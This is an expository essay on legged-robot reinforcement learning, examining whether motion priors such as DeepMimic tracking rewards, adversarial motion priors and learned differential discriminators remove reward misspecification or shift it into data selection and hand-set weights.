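# Do motion priors solve reward misspecification in learned locomotion, or move it into the data and the style terms?

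## What a motion prior replaces, and what is in dispute

Many legged robots now walk using a policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into joint movements. Engineers train the policy by reinforcement learning. The robot tries different actions, a hand-written formula called the reward scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more frequent. Most of this training happens in a physics simulator, where a robot can fall thousands of times without damage.

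Engineers use a reward to specify what a robot should do, but a loosely written reward often produces useless movement that scores well. This is called reward misspecification, which means that maximising the reward does not produce the behaviour its designer intended. A common remedy is to record a person or an animal and reward the policy for moving similarly. Such a recording, or an animation used in the same way, is a reference motion, and a motion prior is any use of reference motions to favour some movements over others during training. The dispute is whether motion priors remove the misspecification or move it from the reward formula into the choice of reference motions and the rules for comparing the robot's movement with them.

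### How a policy learns to walk

*Booster Lab* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up for a humanoid robot called the Booster T1. Every 0.02 seconds, the network takes in the recent joint angles and velocities, the tilt and rotation of the trunk, its own previous outputs and a velocity command. It outputs a target angle for each of 21 joints, and low-level controllers drive the joints towards those targets. The simulator computes the resulting motion in steps of 0.005 seconds, and the reward function scores each new state. An episode lasts up to 20 simulated seconds, and 4,096 simulated robots run in parallel.

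*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) describes how the learning step works. The algorithm estimates the total reward it should expect from each state, compares that estimate with the total that followed an action, and makes the actions that beat the estimate more likely. The reward is the only part of this loop that refers to walking.

The task reward, the part that scores how well the robot follows its command, is usually short. For walking, it is highest when the trunk moves at the commanded velocity and falls as the difference grows. On the T1, the command is three numbers (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate), while the policy issues over a thousand joint targets a second. Gravity and balance rule out most combinations of targets, but a great many remain, and the task reward ranks them only by how closely the trunk matches the commanded velocity.

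Some of the remaining gaits are exploit gaits, which score well on the written reward in ways the designer did not intend, often by taking advantage of inaccuracies in the simulator. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) mention that rewarding forward velocity commonly produces flailing limbs and violent ground contacts. Their simulated robot dog, when trained on the task reward alone, moved by vibrating its feet against the ground.

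A perfect simulator would not eliminate reward misspecification. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) describes training a real robot with a reward for forward speed, which was at first measured along the robot's own forward axis. The robot dived onto its head, because a body pitching nose-down moves fast along that axis. Projecting the velocity onto the ground plane fixed this.

Current benchmarks still have the same problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which language models write the rewards, and scores the resulting policies partly on HumanoidBench, a suite of simulated humanoid tasks with its own reference rewards. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters (two of the paper's authors) judged all nine unnatural. To check whether reinforcement learning was responsible for the odd behavior, the researchers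 also scripted two controllers by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the learned policies, which puts the fault in the reward.

### The older remedy

The traditional fix is to add regularisation terms, which are hand-written penalties on quantities such as torque, joint limits and abrupt actions. *Learning to Control Emulated Muscles in Real Robots* (2024) reports that there are usually dozens of cost terms, all tuned by experts. Escontrela and colleagues used a shorter list of 13 terms as their baseline. It penalises bouncing, tilting, high torque, sudden changes of action, collisions and hard footfalls, among other things, and rewards long steps. Its weights range from 10 for exceeding a joint limit to 0.00000025 for joint acceleration. Although part of that range only offsets differences in units, someone still had to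 find each weight.

The weights interact. If the torque penalty is too weak, the flailing comes back, and if it is too strong, standing still earns more reward than walking. Each weight is a hand-set choice, a term that here covers any weight, feature, clip selection or threshold that a designer fixes and that changes the learned behaviour. In the *DeepMimic* paper, Peng and colleagues complain that such penalties take considerable human insight to write and often improve the gait only modestly.

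One reward term also tends to create the need for another. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) gives an example. A reward for matching a velocity at every instant favours gaits that keep the trunk's speed nearly constant, so policies trot and take many tiny steps to keep the trunk from swaying. Designers then add a reward for the time each foot spends in the air to offset this unintended effect. Rewarding the robot for reaching a position instead removed the need for the air-time term.

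Most penalties of this sort are added to correct a fault that someone has already seen in a robot's walking, so a policy can still learn other faults that no penalty covers.

### Two ways of using a recording

Motion capture records the positions of a set of points on a performer's body over time. A robot cannot use this recording directly because its limbs have different proportions, its joints have different limits, and its feet meet the ground differently. Retargeting converts the recording into joint angles and positions for the robot's body, typically by solving each frame for the joint angles that put the feet and other key points in the right places. The converted motion can have feet that slide, limbs that pass through each other, or contacts that no real robot could hold. According to *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026), motion datasets already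 contain artifacts before retargeting adds more, and the resulting reference motion may be physically impossible to follow.

A reference motion also contains poses but no forces. The policy must still learn by trial and error which actions produce the movement, which is why training uses the recordings to define a reward.

A tracking reward increases as the simulated body more closely matches one reference motion, frame by frame. In *DeepMimic*, the standard example, a clock variable runs from the beginning of the clip to its end, and at each step the reward function compares the body with the frame for that moment. This copies single clips very closely, but someone has to define the error, and a large collection of clips also requires a way to select which one the robot should follow.

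A style reward removes the requirement to match a clip frame by frame. *AMP* (adversarial motion priors; Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network, the discriminator, alongside the policy. The discriminator learns to distinguish very short stretches of movement in the dataset from those the policy produces, and the policy earns reward when the discriminator classifies its movement as recorded. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences, and the policy then trains against those. The policy doesn't need a clock, and it may combine clips or depart from them where the task requires it. Designers usually add the style reward to a task reward, each with a weight.

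### The case for recordings

People recognise a good walk at once but cannot write down what makes it good. *AMP* (Peng et al.) observes that examples of natural movement are common, while the properties that make it natural are hard to identify and harder to reproduce in a controller. When a person walks, the arms, hips and knees all vary together. A clip for a humanoid with 29 joints, at 50 frames a second, holds 1,450 joint angles per second, with thousands of correlations among them. The clip contains these correlations even though no engineer could list them. It may also carry properties that nobody thought to ask for, and *AMP* names safety and energy efficiency as examples.

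Because the total reward adds a task term and a resemblance term, a policy that vibrates or flails still collects its task reward but loses most of the reward for resemblance. If resemblance has enough weight, the exploit no longer raises the total. This holds even for exploits that no engineer has seen yet, which a list of penalties cannot guarantee.

Results at larger scale strengthen the argument. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA project, used 700 hours of motion capture to train one tracking policy for a humanoid "without manual reward engineering". The same reward function served for walking, dancing, sword fighting and crawling, whereas the penalty-writing approach would have needed a new reward for each. On kinds of movement absent from the training data, the largest model stayed close to the reference in 99.6% of clips. Given velocity commands of up to 5 m/s in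 simulation, it remained upright in 197 of 200 runs, against 86 of 200 for a controller built specifically for locomotion. The tracking policy also had more data and a planner that turned commands into reference motions, so that gap has several possible causes.

### The case that the specification has only moved

The same paper can also support the opposing argument. The reward function of Luo and colleagues has twelve weighted terms. Seven measure tracking error in different parts of the body, each with its own weight and tolerance, and the team started from training settings tuned in an earlier project. The other five are conventional penalties. The "anti-shake" penalty applies to fast rotation of the wrists and head, which suggests that tracking alone did not keep them steady. The team also discarded some clips after retargeting, including stair climbing and seated activities, and trained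 on 611 of the 700 hours. All of these are decisions about what the robot should do, but they are made in a data filter and a table of weights, where fewer people will think to look for them.

A style reward makes the designer's choices even harder to see. The discriminator compares only the quantities the designer feeds into it, and *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) points out that choosing these is much like choosing reward terms. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also notes that a prior learned from an entire dataset does not separate the clips that suit the task from those that don't, so it may steer the policy towards irrelevant or conflicting movements.

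The gait also depends on how imitation is weighted against the task. In *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation* (2023), a humanoid policy trained on imitation alone used its whole body but walked unsteadily. With a low imitation weight, the policy quickly earned its reward for following the velocity command, but the imitation reward never rose and the gait was unnatural. Only a balance of imitation, velocity and penalty terms produced a gait that was both natural and resistant to pushes. A motion prior therefore stops exploits from being rewarded only above some imitation weight, which a person has to find.

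A defender of recordings can accept all of this and still argue that the remaining choices are preferable. Twelve terms that serve for thousands of movements take less work than a dozen for each, and anyone can watch a clip and check whether it shows the right movement, but nobody can check a coefficient on joint acceleration that way. That seems right for single clips, but the argument is weaker for a collection of 300,000, which nobody watches in full, and weaker still for the conversion to the robot. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) notes, without taking a side, that shaping a reward by hand requires expertise and engineering effort and that imitation depends heavily on the quality and coverage of the data.

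### Three claims and four questions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that a motion prior leaves fewer choices to set by hand, that it produces fewer gaits that exploit the reward, and that it gives a specification closer to what the designer intended. A method can achieve one of these without the others.

A bare velocity reward involves very few choices and is the classic source of exploit gaits. *Booster Lab* involves many more choices. It uses 19 weighted task and penalty terms alongside the style reward, and its clips go through five stages of selection, repair, retargeting, augmentation and filtering before training. One of the 19 terms holds the feet about 20 centimetres apart when the robot has no command to move sideways, which is the sort of detail about how to walk that the recordings should supply. The policy walked and ran on the physical robot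 at up to 2 m/s, which a gait that relied on simulator errors would be unlikely to do. However, Chen and colleagues do not report a run without the style reward, so how much of the good behaviour it accounts for remains unknown.

Suppose an engineer trains a robot on recordings of a lame dog. The robot stops vibrating and the reward needs fewer penalties, but the robot limps. Some real training data contains similar motion. The *SONIC* training set includes 9,386 clips in a category called "injured", as well as drunk and zombie walks, and a tracking reward scores an accurate limp as highly as an accurate stride. *SONIC* includes this variety deliberately, because a user picks the style afterwards. In a dataset pooled without inspection, the same clips would be a mistake, and the reward would not reveal it.

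Closeness to the designer's intention is also the hardest of the three to measure. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters' scores for whether a policy had completed its task correlated at 0.83, but their scores for naturalness correlated at only 0.54. They hardly differed on the humanoid tasks, where they gave the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings. They were uncertain about robot arms and assistive robots. So raters can easily agree on gross failures, but they may not agree as easily on a gait that is nearly right.

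Four questions, put to each system in turn, keep the claims apart:

1. Which hand-set choices disappeared?
2. Which new ones appeared?
3. Did the exploit gait go away?
4. How does a remaining error show itself?

Any count of the design choices has to include the many that lie outside the reward. *A Walk in the Park* reports natural-looking gaits from a very simple reward, but only after the researchers chose suitable sensor inputs and joint commands for the policy. Finding out whether a motion prior has removed an exploit gait also takes an experiment. The cleanest test is to train the same robot on the same task with and without the prior, but many papers skip it.

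An error that makes a robot dive onto its head is obvious within seconds, but a gap in the recordings can go undetected for much longer. If the training set has no stair climbing, a policy may cross a flat floor flawlessly every day, and no one may notice the omission until someone sends the robot upstairs.

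## A robot dog trained on 4.5 seconds of a German shepherd

In March 2022, Escontrela and colleagues replaced a long hand-written reward with 4.5 seconds of recordings of a dog. The resulting policy worked on a real Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms and has 12 motorised joints. On the project's web page, *Leveraging adversarial motion priors for robot locomotion* (2022), the team argue that long reward functions are tedious to write and often suit only one robot, and that a small amount of reference data can produce efficient movement "with minimal engineering effort".

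This experiment is the founding case for the view that motion priors can substitute for reward design. The SONIC recordings of 2025 are about half a million times longer, but researchers still cite the experiment as the standard example of its method. *Adversarial Priors Unleashed with Soft Actor Critic* (2025) does so, and also criticises work on imitating animals for often putting performance tuning ahead of analysing the design. The 2022 team also trained the A1 without the motion prior, so readers can see what the recordings changed.

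### How the recordings become a reward

Peng and colleagues had introduced adversarial motion priors a year earlier, for animated characters in simulation, and Escontrela and colleagues took over their formulas.

The team first retargeted the clips to the A1, then computed velocities from the differences between successive frames. Each frame gives a state, which consists of the joint angles and velocities, the positions of the feet, and the speed and rotation of the trunk. Two successive states form a transition, written (s, s′). At the policy's rate of 30 steps a second, 4.5 seconds of motion gives about 135 transitions.

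The discriminator takes in one transition and outputs one number, D. Its target is +1 for transitions from the dog data and −1 for transitions from the policy, and the algorithm adjusts the network to minimise this sum:

average over dog data of (D − 1)² + average over policy data of (D + 1)² + (w/2) × average over dog data of ‖∇D‖²

The two squared differences measure how far the scores are from their targets. The term with ∇D is a gradient penalty, which penalizes the discriminator for steep changes in its score around a recorded transition. The coefficient w, which both teams set to 10, sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the slope can push the policy past the recorded movement, then back too far in the other direction. When Peng and colleagues tested the method with one component removed at a time, the results were worst without the gradient penalty. Performance fluctuated widely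 during training, and the finished movements had visible faults.

A second formula turns the score into the style reward:

style reward = max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²]

A transition with D = 1, which the discriminator firmly classifies as the dog's, earns the full reward of 1. At D = 0, where the classification is uncertain, the reward is still 0.75. The reward falls to 0 at D = −1, and the max keeps it there for lower scores.

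Without the gradient penalty, the score that minimises the squared errors for a transition is (p − q)/(p + q), where p is the transition's frequency in the dog data and q is its frequency in the policy's own movement. A transition that never appears in the dog data has p = 0, so it scores −1 and earns no style reward. A policy that reproduced the recordings perfectly would have p = q everywhere, so its score would be 0 and its style reward 0.75. The policy can therefore raise its style reward only by making its movements statistically more like the dog's.

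The task reward scores how well the robot follows its velocity command, and the total reward at each step is

0.65 × style reward + 0.35 × task reward

With these weights, vibrating earns less reward than moving like the dog. If the task reward peaks at 1, a policy that vibrates its feet and follows the command perfectly, but never moves like the dog, earns 0.35 per step. A policy that moves exactly like the dog earns about 0.49 from style alone, and about 0.84 if it also follows the command.

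The team ran 5,280 simulated robots in parallel. The algorithm updated both networks after each batch of 126,720 transitions. Training took 16 hours on one graphics processor and covered about 4.2 years of simulated walking.

### Three rewards on the same robot

The experiment compared three policies in simulation: one trained with the task reward alone, one with the task reward plus the learned style reward, and one with the task reward plus the baseline list of 13 hand-written style terms. The team credit the hand-written version to Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, although that paper lists only nine terms, two of which score how well the robot follows its command.

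The team measured the speed each policy reached and its cost of transport, counting only the motors' positive mechanical power. A value of 1 means that moving the robot one metre forwards takes as much work as lifting it one metre.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured speed, task reward only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Measured speed, hand-written terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
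| Measured speed, learned style reward | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Cost of transport, task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Cost of transport, hand-written terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport, learned style reward | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

In the text, Escontrela and colleagues report a range of 1.37 to 1.65 for the hand-written reward, but the highest value in their table is 1.54. The discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking.

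This is a good result for anyone who hopes to stop writing penalties. The vibrating gait disappeared when the team replaced all 13 hand-written style terms with a learned style reward. The learned reward also lowered the cost of transport by between 21% and 32%, depending on the speed. On the real A1, the policy steered through a course with sharp turns. When the commanded speed jumped from 1 to 2 m/s, it switched from a pace, in which the two legs on one side swing together, to a canter with all four feet briefly off the ground. Nobody had written a rule for that change of gait. The team also varied friction, body mass and motor strength during training and pushed the simulated robots at random, so the transfer to hardware can't be attributed to the motion prior alone.

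Task-only training followed the speed command best, with an average error under 0.02 m/s, but its gait was useless. This shows reward misspecification, since the useless gait scored highest on the quantity that the designer wrote down. The policy with the learned style reward was too slow at every speed, reaching 1.52 m/s at a command of 1.6 m/s. The policy with hand-written terms was too fast by a similar margin, and both had an average error of 0.06 m/s.

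The reward formula penalises a small shortfall in speed only slightly. If the task reward again peaks at 1, running steadily 0.08 m/s too slowly lowers the total reward by less than 0.03, and an increase of just over 0.04 in the style reward makes up for it. The recordings may also contribute to the shortfall. According to the team, the clips do not show the dog moving at the tested speeds, and trunk speed is among the discriminator's inputs, so the discriminator can penalise the robot for obeying the command. *In-between Motion Generation Based Multi-Style Quadruped Robot Locomotion* (2025) likewise attributes poor velocity tracking and instability to scarce motion capture data, which it describes as a constraint on work with adversarial motion priors. Neither explanation has been tested directly on the A1, as training with more clips or a different style weight would have done.

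The hand-written terms also removed the vibration. They lowered the cost of transport at 0.4 m/s from 14.03 to 1.54, and the learned style reward lowered it slightly more, to 1.07. At each of the four speeds, the hand-written terms achieved more than 90% of the reduction that the style reward did. The experiment therefore shows that 4.5 seconds of recordings can replace 13 penalties on this robot with somewhat better results, but it doesn't show that the recordings stop an exploit that penalties could not.

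The comparison also depends on how good the penalties were. Rudin and colleagues wrote their reward for a different purpose, training policies within minutes, mainly for ANYmal, a heavier robot that had to cross slopes and stairs. Their early policies often dragged a leg or held the trunk too high or too low, and the team tuned the weights until these faults went away. When they moved to the A1 in simulation, they reduced the torque penalties and changed the default joint positions. The 2022 paper describes no comparable tuning of its 13-term version. A few days of tuning might have narrowed the efficiency gap or shown that it was real.

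### What the designer still chooses

Two weights replaced thirteen, and the two amount to one because only the ratio between task and style affects which gait is best. The choice of that ratio is still open. Peng and colleagues had used 0.5 for each, while *Tutorial 7*, a guide to training the Asimov robot on its maker's forum, uses 0.7 for the task and 0.3 for the style. Escontrela and colleagues report only one pair of weights, 0.65 and 0.35. The gradient penalty also has a coefficient, and the task reward has separate weights for linear speed and turning.

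The remaining choices, a German shepherd and 4.5 seconds of its motion, are easier to overlook because they are not numbers in a formula. The recordings came from *Mode-adaptive neural networks for quadruped motion control* (Zhang, Starke and colleagues, 2018), a paper on animating four-legged characters. They ran to 30 minutes and covered walking, jumping and sitting as well as faster gaits, according to *generating motion with neural networks motion capture*, a post on the engineering blog of the game studio Nordeus. The robot's designers used about one four-hundredth of that, in short clips of pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot.

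That list has no walking clip, and at 0.8 m/s the robot paces instead of walking. *Positioning of pivot points in quadrupedal locomotion* reports that dogs prefer to walk at low speeds and change to the more economical trot at a Froude number of about 0.5. The Froude number is speed squared divided by the product of hip height and gravitational acceleration, and it allows comparisons between animals of different sizes. For the A1 at 0.8 m/s it is roughly 0.24, so a dog with legs of that length would normally be walking. The missing clip is the obvious explanation, but only a second training run with walking added could confirm it.

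This error is much harder to notice than the vibrating feet. A pacing robot looks like a dog, because some dogs pace. The team describe pacing as the optimal gait at low speeds without comparing it with a walk. A viewer who had not seen the list of clips would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Larger gaps in the data do more harm. Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to move at commanded speeds of 1 to 5 m/s. With clips of walking, jogging and running, it earned 0.90 of the maximum task reward and changed gait as the commanded speed rose. With walking clips alone it earned 0.46, because it kept walking when it needed to run. With running clips alone it earned 0.63 and could not go slowly enough. The researchers weighted task and style equally, but the task reward could not make up for the missing gaits.

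The discriminator's inputs are also chosen by hand, and a poor choice can bring back the original problem. In *AMP*, Peng and colleagues removed the velocities from the inputs and trained a character on a clip of someone rolling on the floor. Instead of rolling, the character tended to settle into a fixed pose on the ground. It was exploiting the style reward much as the vibrating dog had exploited the task reward. Including the velocities helped prevent this, but a character meant to copy a front flip still sometimes shuffled forwards to avoid falling.

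The A1's discriminator receives velocities but not torques or contact forces, because recordings of a dog don't contain them. Several of the 13 discarded terms penalised those quantities. The style reward replaces those terms only where excessive force changes the movement, as when feet vibrate. If two legs pushed steadily against each other, the movement would look the same, so the discriminator could not detect the pushing. The measured cost of transport would not reflect it either, since a motor that holds still under load delivers no mechanical power. The policy ran on real hardware, so the problem can't have been severe, but nothing in the reward prevented it.

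Apart from the reward, the team also started each simulated episode with the robot in a state drawn at random from the dog data, so it might begin in the middle of a canter. The policy could then train on a fast gait before it had learned how to enter one. These starting states may account for some of the benefit. A run with the same starting states but no style reward would show how much, but the paper does not include one.

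### The method or the dog

Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the robot's low cost of transport probably comes from the animal. Evolution has given dogs efficient ways of moving, and they think the policy extracts some of this efficiency from the recordings, including the habit of changing gait with speed. If they are right, the recordings supplied a valuable efficiency that nobody had asked for. If the efficiency comes from the method instead, any smooth reference motion might have worked as well.

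The hand-written terms achieved most of the saving with no animal data. The learned style reward beat those terms by 21% to 32%, which a weak baseline could explain. The 13 terms penalise torque and acceleration separately, but none of them penalises mechanical power, which the cost of transport measures. The difference in speed can't explain the gap, because although the policy with hand-written terms ran slightly faster, its cost of transport was almost the same at 0.88 m/s as at 1.67 m/s.

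An earlier experiment on the same model of robot, the A1, used no recordings but did include power in the reward. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), Fu, Kumar and colleagues rewarded the robot for moving straight ahead at a target speed and for not falling, and subtracted the power used by its motors. They trained a separate policy for each of three speeds. The robot walked at 0.375 m/s, trotted at 0.9 m/s and used a bouncing gait at 1.5 m/s, and all three gaits worked on the real machine. Without the power term, every policy made the robot tap its feet at high frequency, an exploit gait much like the one that the German shepherd data removed.

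On this robot, a single hand-written term could stop the vibration and produce gaits that resemble an animal's, but only when the simulated ground was uneven. All ten training runs on flat ground ended in unnatural and unstable gaits. A single policy for the whole range of speeds used only walking and trotting gaits unless the researchers first trained it to copy the three specialists. The policy trained on dog clips handled a range of speeds without that extra stage.

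The energy figures from the two experiments are hard to compare. Fu and colleagues report 30.7, 41.2 and 90.7 units of energy per metre for their three gaits in simulation. If the units are joules, dividing by the robot's weight gives a cost of transport of roughly 0.26, 0.35 and 0.77, well below the 0.93 to 1.12 of the policy trained on dog clips. However, their formula subtracts power absorbed in braking from power spent in pushing, while the 2022 formula counts only the pushing, and the two teams used different simulators. We can't tell from these figures which policy was more efficient, but nothing in them suggests that the A1 needs dog motion data to move efficiently. The only direct comparison is a video on the project's web page of an informal race between the two policies.

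A dog's efficiency also may not carry over to the robot. A German shepherd's gait is efficient for an animal with its muscles, flexible spine and leg weight, but the A1 has electric motors and a rigid trunk. Fu and colleagues had already warned that reference motions can make a robot look realistic without being efficient for that robot. They compared the Froude numbers at which their A1 used each gait with those of real animals and found that sheep were the closest match.

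Two more training runs would largely settle the question. One would add a power term, tuned for the A1, to the hand-written reward. The other would give the discriminator equally smooth clips of a gait known to waste energy. If the cost of transport stayed near 1 with the wasteful clips, little of the robot's efficiency came from the German shepherd. If it rose, the efficiency did come from the animal, and the robot would learn any inefficiency in a future dataset the same way.

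## Acrobatic clips: the tracking reward has weights of its own

A style reward lets a policy rearrange the recorded movements, as the robot dog's policy did when it changed gait with speed. A tracking reward removes most of that freedom. When a simulated character has to reproduce one backflip frame by frame, the clip specifies where every limb should be at every moment, so the designer seems to have little left to decide.

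No policy matches a clip perfectly, so someone still has to decide which mismatches matter. One character might rotate correctly but land half a metre from the right spot, while another lands on the spot with its arms in the wrong place. Numbers in the tracking reward, rather than the clip, determine which error is penalized more, and in DeepMimic a person sets those numbers.

### How DeepMimic adds up the errors

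At every step, DeepMimic computes several squared errors and turns each one into a score between 0 and 1:

score = exp(−scale × squared error)

The tracking reward is a weighted sum of scores, each equal to 1 when the match to the clip is perfect. In 2018, Peng and colleagues used four terms, covering joint rotations (the pose), joint speeds, the positions of the hands and feet (the end-effectors) and the position of the centre of mass. They used the same formula for 24 humanoid skills, from walking to a headspin, and for an animated dragon.

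Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, tested a version with a fifth term for the velocity of the root (the character's pelvis). They used it on a simulated humanoid and a simulated Sony EVAL robot. Each entry below gives a term's weight, then its scale.

| Term | 2018 humanoid | 2025 humanoid | 2025 EVAL robot |
|---|---|---|---|
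| Pose | 0.65, 2 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 1 |
| Joint velocity | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.01 |
| Root velocity | none | 0.15, 5 | 0.5, 10 |
| End-effectors | 0.15, 40 | 0.1, 1 | 0.15, 1 |
| Centre of mass | 0.1, 10 | 0.15, 10 | 0.1, 10 |

The scale determines how large an error must be before the reward falls noticeably. Suppose the centre of mass is 0.2 m from its proper place, so the squared error is 0.04. At a scale of 10, the term is exp(−0.4), or 0.67. Zhang and colleagues also tried scales of 75 and 0.1, which give 0.05 and 0.996 for the same error. At 75, the policy has already lost nearly all of this term's reward, so drifting further reduces the term very little. At 0.1, the error reduces the term by less than half a percent.

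The score changes fastest when the error equals 1/√(2 × scale). For the centre of mass, that is 0.22 m at a scale of 10, 0.08 m at 75 and 2.2 m at 0.1. The designer's choice of scale therefore sets the size of error at which a small correction earns the policy the most reward.

The five-term version also multiplies each joint's error by a separate weight. The humanoid has 14 of these weights, ranging from 0 to 1, which bring the total to 24 hand-set numbers. When Zhang and colleagues moved to the EVAL robot, they had to retune the reward carefully to keep tracking accurate. They set all the joint weights to 1, quadrupled the pose scale and more than tripled the weight on root velocity.

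Later papers reuse these weights and scales or choose new ones. *Learning Diverse Humanoid Tasks via Synthetic Video Scenarios without Real World Data* (2026) keeps the 2018 values for a humanoid robot and calls the weights "empirically chosen". *GPC* (2026), a system for controlling simulated characters, uses five tracking terms, with scales from 0.1 for joint angular velocities to 100 for joint positions. Peng and colleagues conceded in 2018 that the weights need some care. In the 2021 paper on adversarial motion priors, Peng and colleagues abandoned tracking partly because it is difficult to find one error measure that works for all skills.

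### Throwing a ball and missing a flip

A tracking reward can stop a character from exploiting its task reward. DeepMimic trained a simulated humanoid to hit a target about three metres away with a ball. With the task reward alone, the character ran at the target with the ball and hit it in 93% of trials. With a tracking reward for a baseball pitch weighted at 0.7 and the task reward at 0.3, it threw the ball and hit the target in 75%. Throwing was less successful at the task than running, so the tracking reward had to outweigh that disadvantage. With the tracking reward alone, the character hit the target in only 5% of trials, because the clip contains no information about where the target is.

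Getting a character to perform the clip also took two design choices outside the reward formula. DeepMimic, like the robot dog's training, starts each episode at a random moment in the recorded movement. Without this, a policy learning a backflip has to learn to jump before it has learned to land, and a jump that ends in a fall earns less reward than not jumping. DeepMimic also ends the episode early if certain body parts, such as the torso or head, touch the ground, so the character earns no reward for the remaining time.

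Peng and colleagues removed each of these in turn. With both in place, the backflip policy earned 0.791 of the maximum tracking reward. When every episode began from the same fixed state, the character never flipped. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright, but the policy still earned 0.730, or 92% of what it earned for the backflip.

Without early termination, the backflip policy earned only 0.379. Characters trained this way could fall over and mime the movement while lying on the ground, which still earned some reward for matching the pose.

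Strictly speaking, the hop isn't reward misspecification, because the real flip scores higher. The learning algorithm settled on a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves. But the reward's design affects how likely the algorithm is to settle on one, and the designer had to add a rule about starting states to get past it. On the walking clip, the policy earned between 0.974 and 0.981 whether or not Peng and colleagues removed either part, so a team that tested only walking would not have discovered that these choices mattered.

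### Learning the weights

Zhang and colleagues designed the adversarial differential discriminator (ADD) to remove the weights and scales. ADD takes the idea of a discriminator from adversarial motion priors, but its discriminator classifies a list of tracking errors at one moment, written Δ, rather than short stretches of movement as the robot dog's did.

At each step, the method extracts the position, rotation and velocity of the root and of every joint from both the character and the matching frame of the clip. Subtracting one set of features from the other gives Δ. Perfect tracking would make every entry of Δ zero. The discriminator is trained with this all-zero Δ as its only positive example and every Δ that the policy produces as a negative example.

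The discriminator outputs a number D between 0 and 1, and the algorithm adjusts it to maximise this sum:

log D(0) + average of log(1 − D(Δ)) − λ × average of ‖∇D(Δ)‖²

The first two terms push D towards 1 for zero error and towards 0 for the policy's errors. The policy's reward is −log(1 − D(Δ)), which is 0.11 when D is 0.1, 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 2.30 when D is 0.9. The reward is therefore higher when the policy's errors are harder for the discriminator to distinguish from zero error.

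The last term, with coefficient λ, is a gradient penalty like the one used to train the robot dog. Without it, the discriminator could output 1 for an input of exactly zero and 0 for any other input. Every real movement would then get zero reward, whether it was a near miss or a fall. When Zhang and colleagues left the penalty out, training often failed. Applying it only to the positive example, as the robot dog's training did, also gave worse results than applying it to the policy's errors.

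The discriminator's slope with respect to each error acts as that error's weight, and this weight changes during training. As the policy learns one part of the movement, the errors there shrink and become less useful for telling Δ from zero, so the discriminator relies more on the errors that remain large. Zhang and colleagues showed this on a simpler problem by training a network to reproduce a curve that oscillates slowly at one end and rapidly at the other, with the errors at 512 points as the list Δ. As the network learned the slow end, the discriminator put increasing weight on the fast end.

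Other researchers have also used ADD to remove the weights. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) applies it to a simulated human body driven by muscles and says the result needs no manual reward engineering. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) chooses ADD partly for the same reason and partly because the paper's training method needs a reward with a usable gradient.

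### What the learned weights changed

Zhang and colleagues compared the learned reward with the five-term weighted sum on 13 single clips and two large collections. They trained five policies per clip from different random seeds and measured the average position error of the root and joints. This table shows some of the results, in metres.

| Motion | Weighted sum | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
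| Walk | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Run | 0.013 | 0.165 |
| Backflip | 0.111 | 0.062 |
| Cartwheel | 0.144 | 0.017 |
| Sideflip | 0.138 | 0.145 |
| Roll | 0.115 | 0.152 |
| Double Kong (a parkour vault over boxes) | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| DanceDB, 47 minutes of dance | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| LaFAN1 subset, 91 minutes of varied movement | 0.029 | 0.028 |

The learned reward gave a lower error than the weighted sum on seven of the 13 clips, a higher one on five and the same on the walk. Its largest gain was on the Double Kong. It was also more consistent on some of the acrobatics. Half of the weighted-sum runs on the backflip and cartwheel got stuck in poor solutions, which is why the weighted sum's average error on the cartwheel is high.

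On the two large collections, the position errors were almost equal, but policies trained with the learned reward tracked joint velocities about 23% more accurately. Their dancers also moved smoothly, while those trained on the weighted sum visibly jittered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have narrowed this gap. Training with the learned reward also took longer, ten days instead of seven on the LaFAN1 subset.

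The learned reward's worst result was on ordinary locomotion. On the running clip, its position error was 0.165 m, more than twelve times that of the weighted sum and about the same as the 0.163 m of a policy trained with a style reward, which doesn't track positions. The runner's joint velocities were more accurate than with the weighted sum, so its limbs were moving well but its body was in the wrong place. The position error is an average over the root and 14 joints, so if it lay entirely in the root, the pelvis would be about 2.5 m from where it should be. On the EVAL robot, the learned reward likewise tracked kicks and punches better than the weighted sum but walking worse, with a walking error of 0.036 m against 0.013 m.

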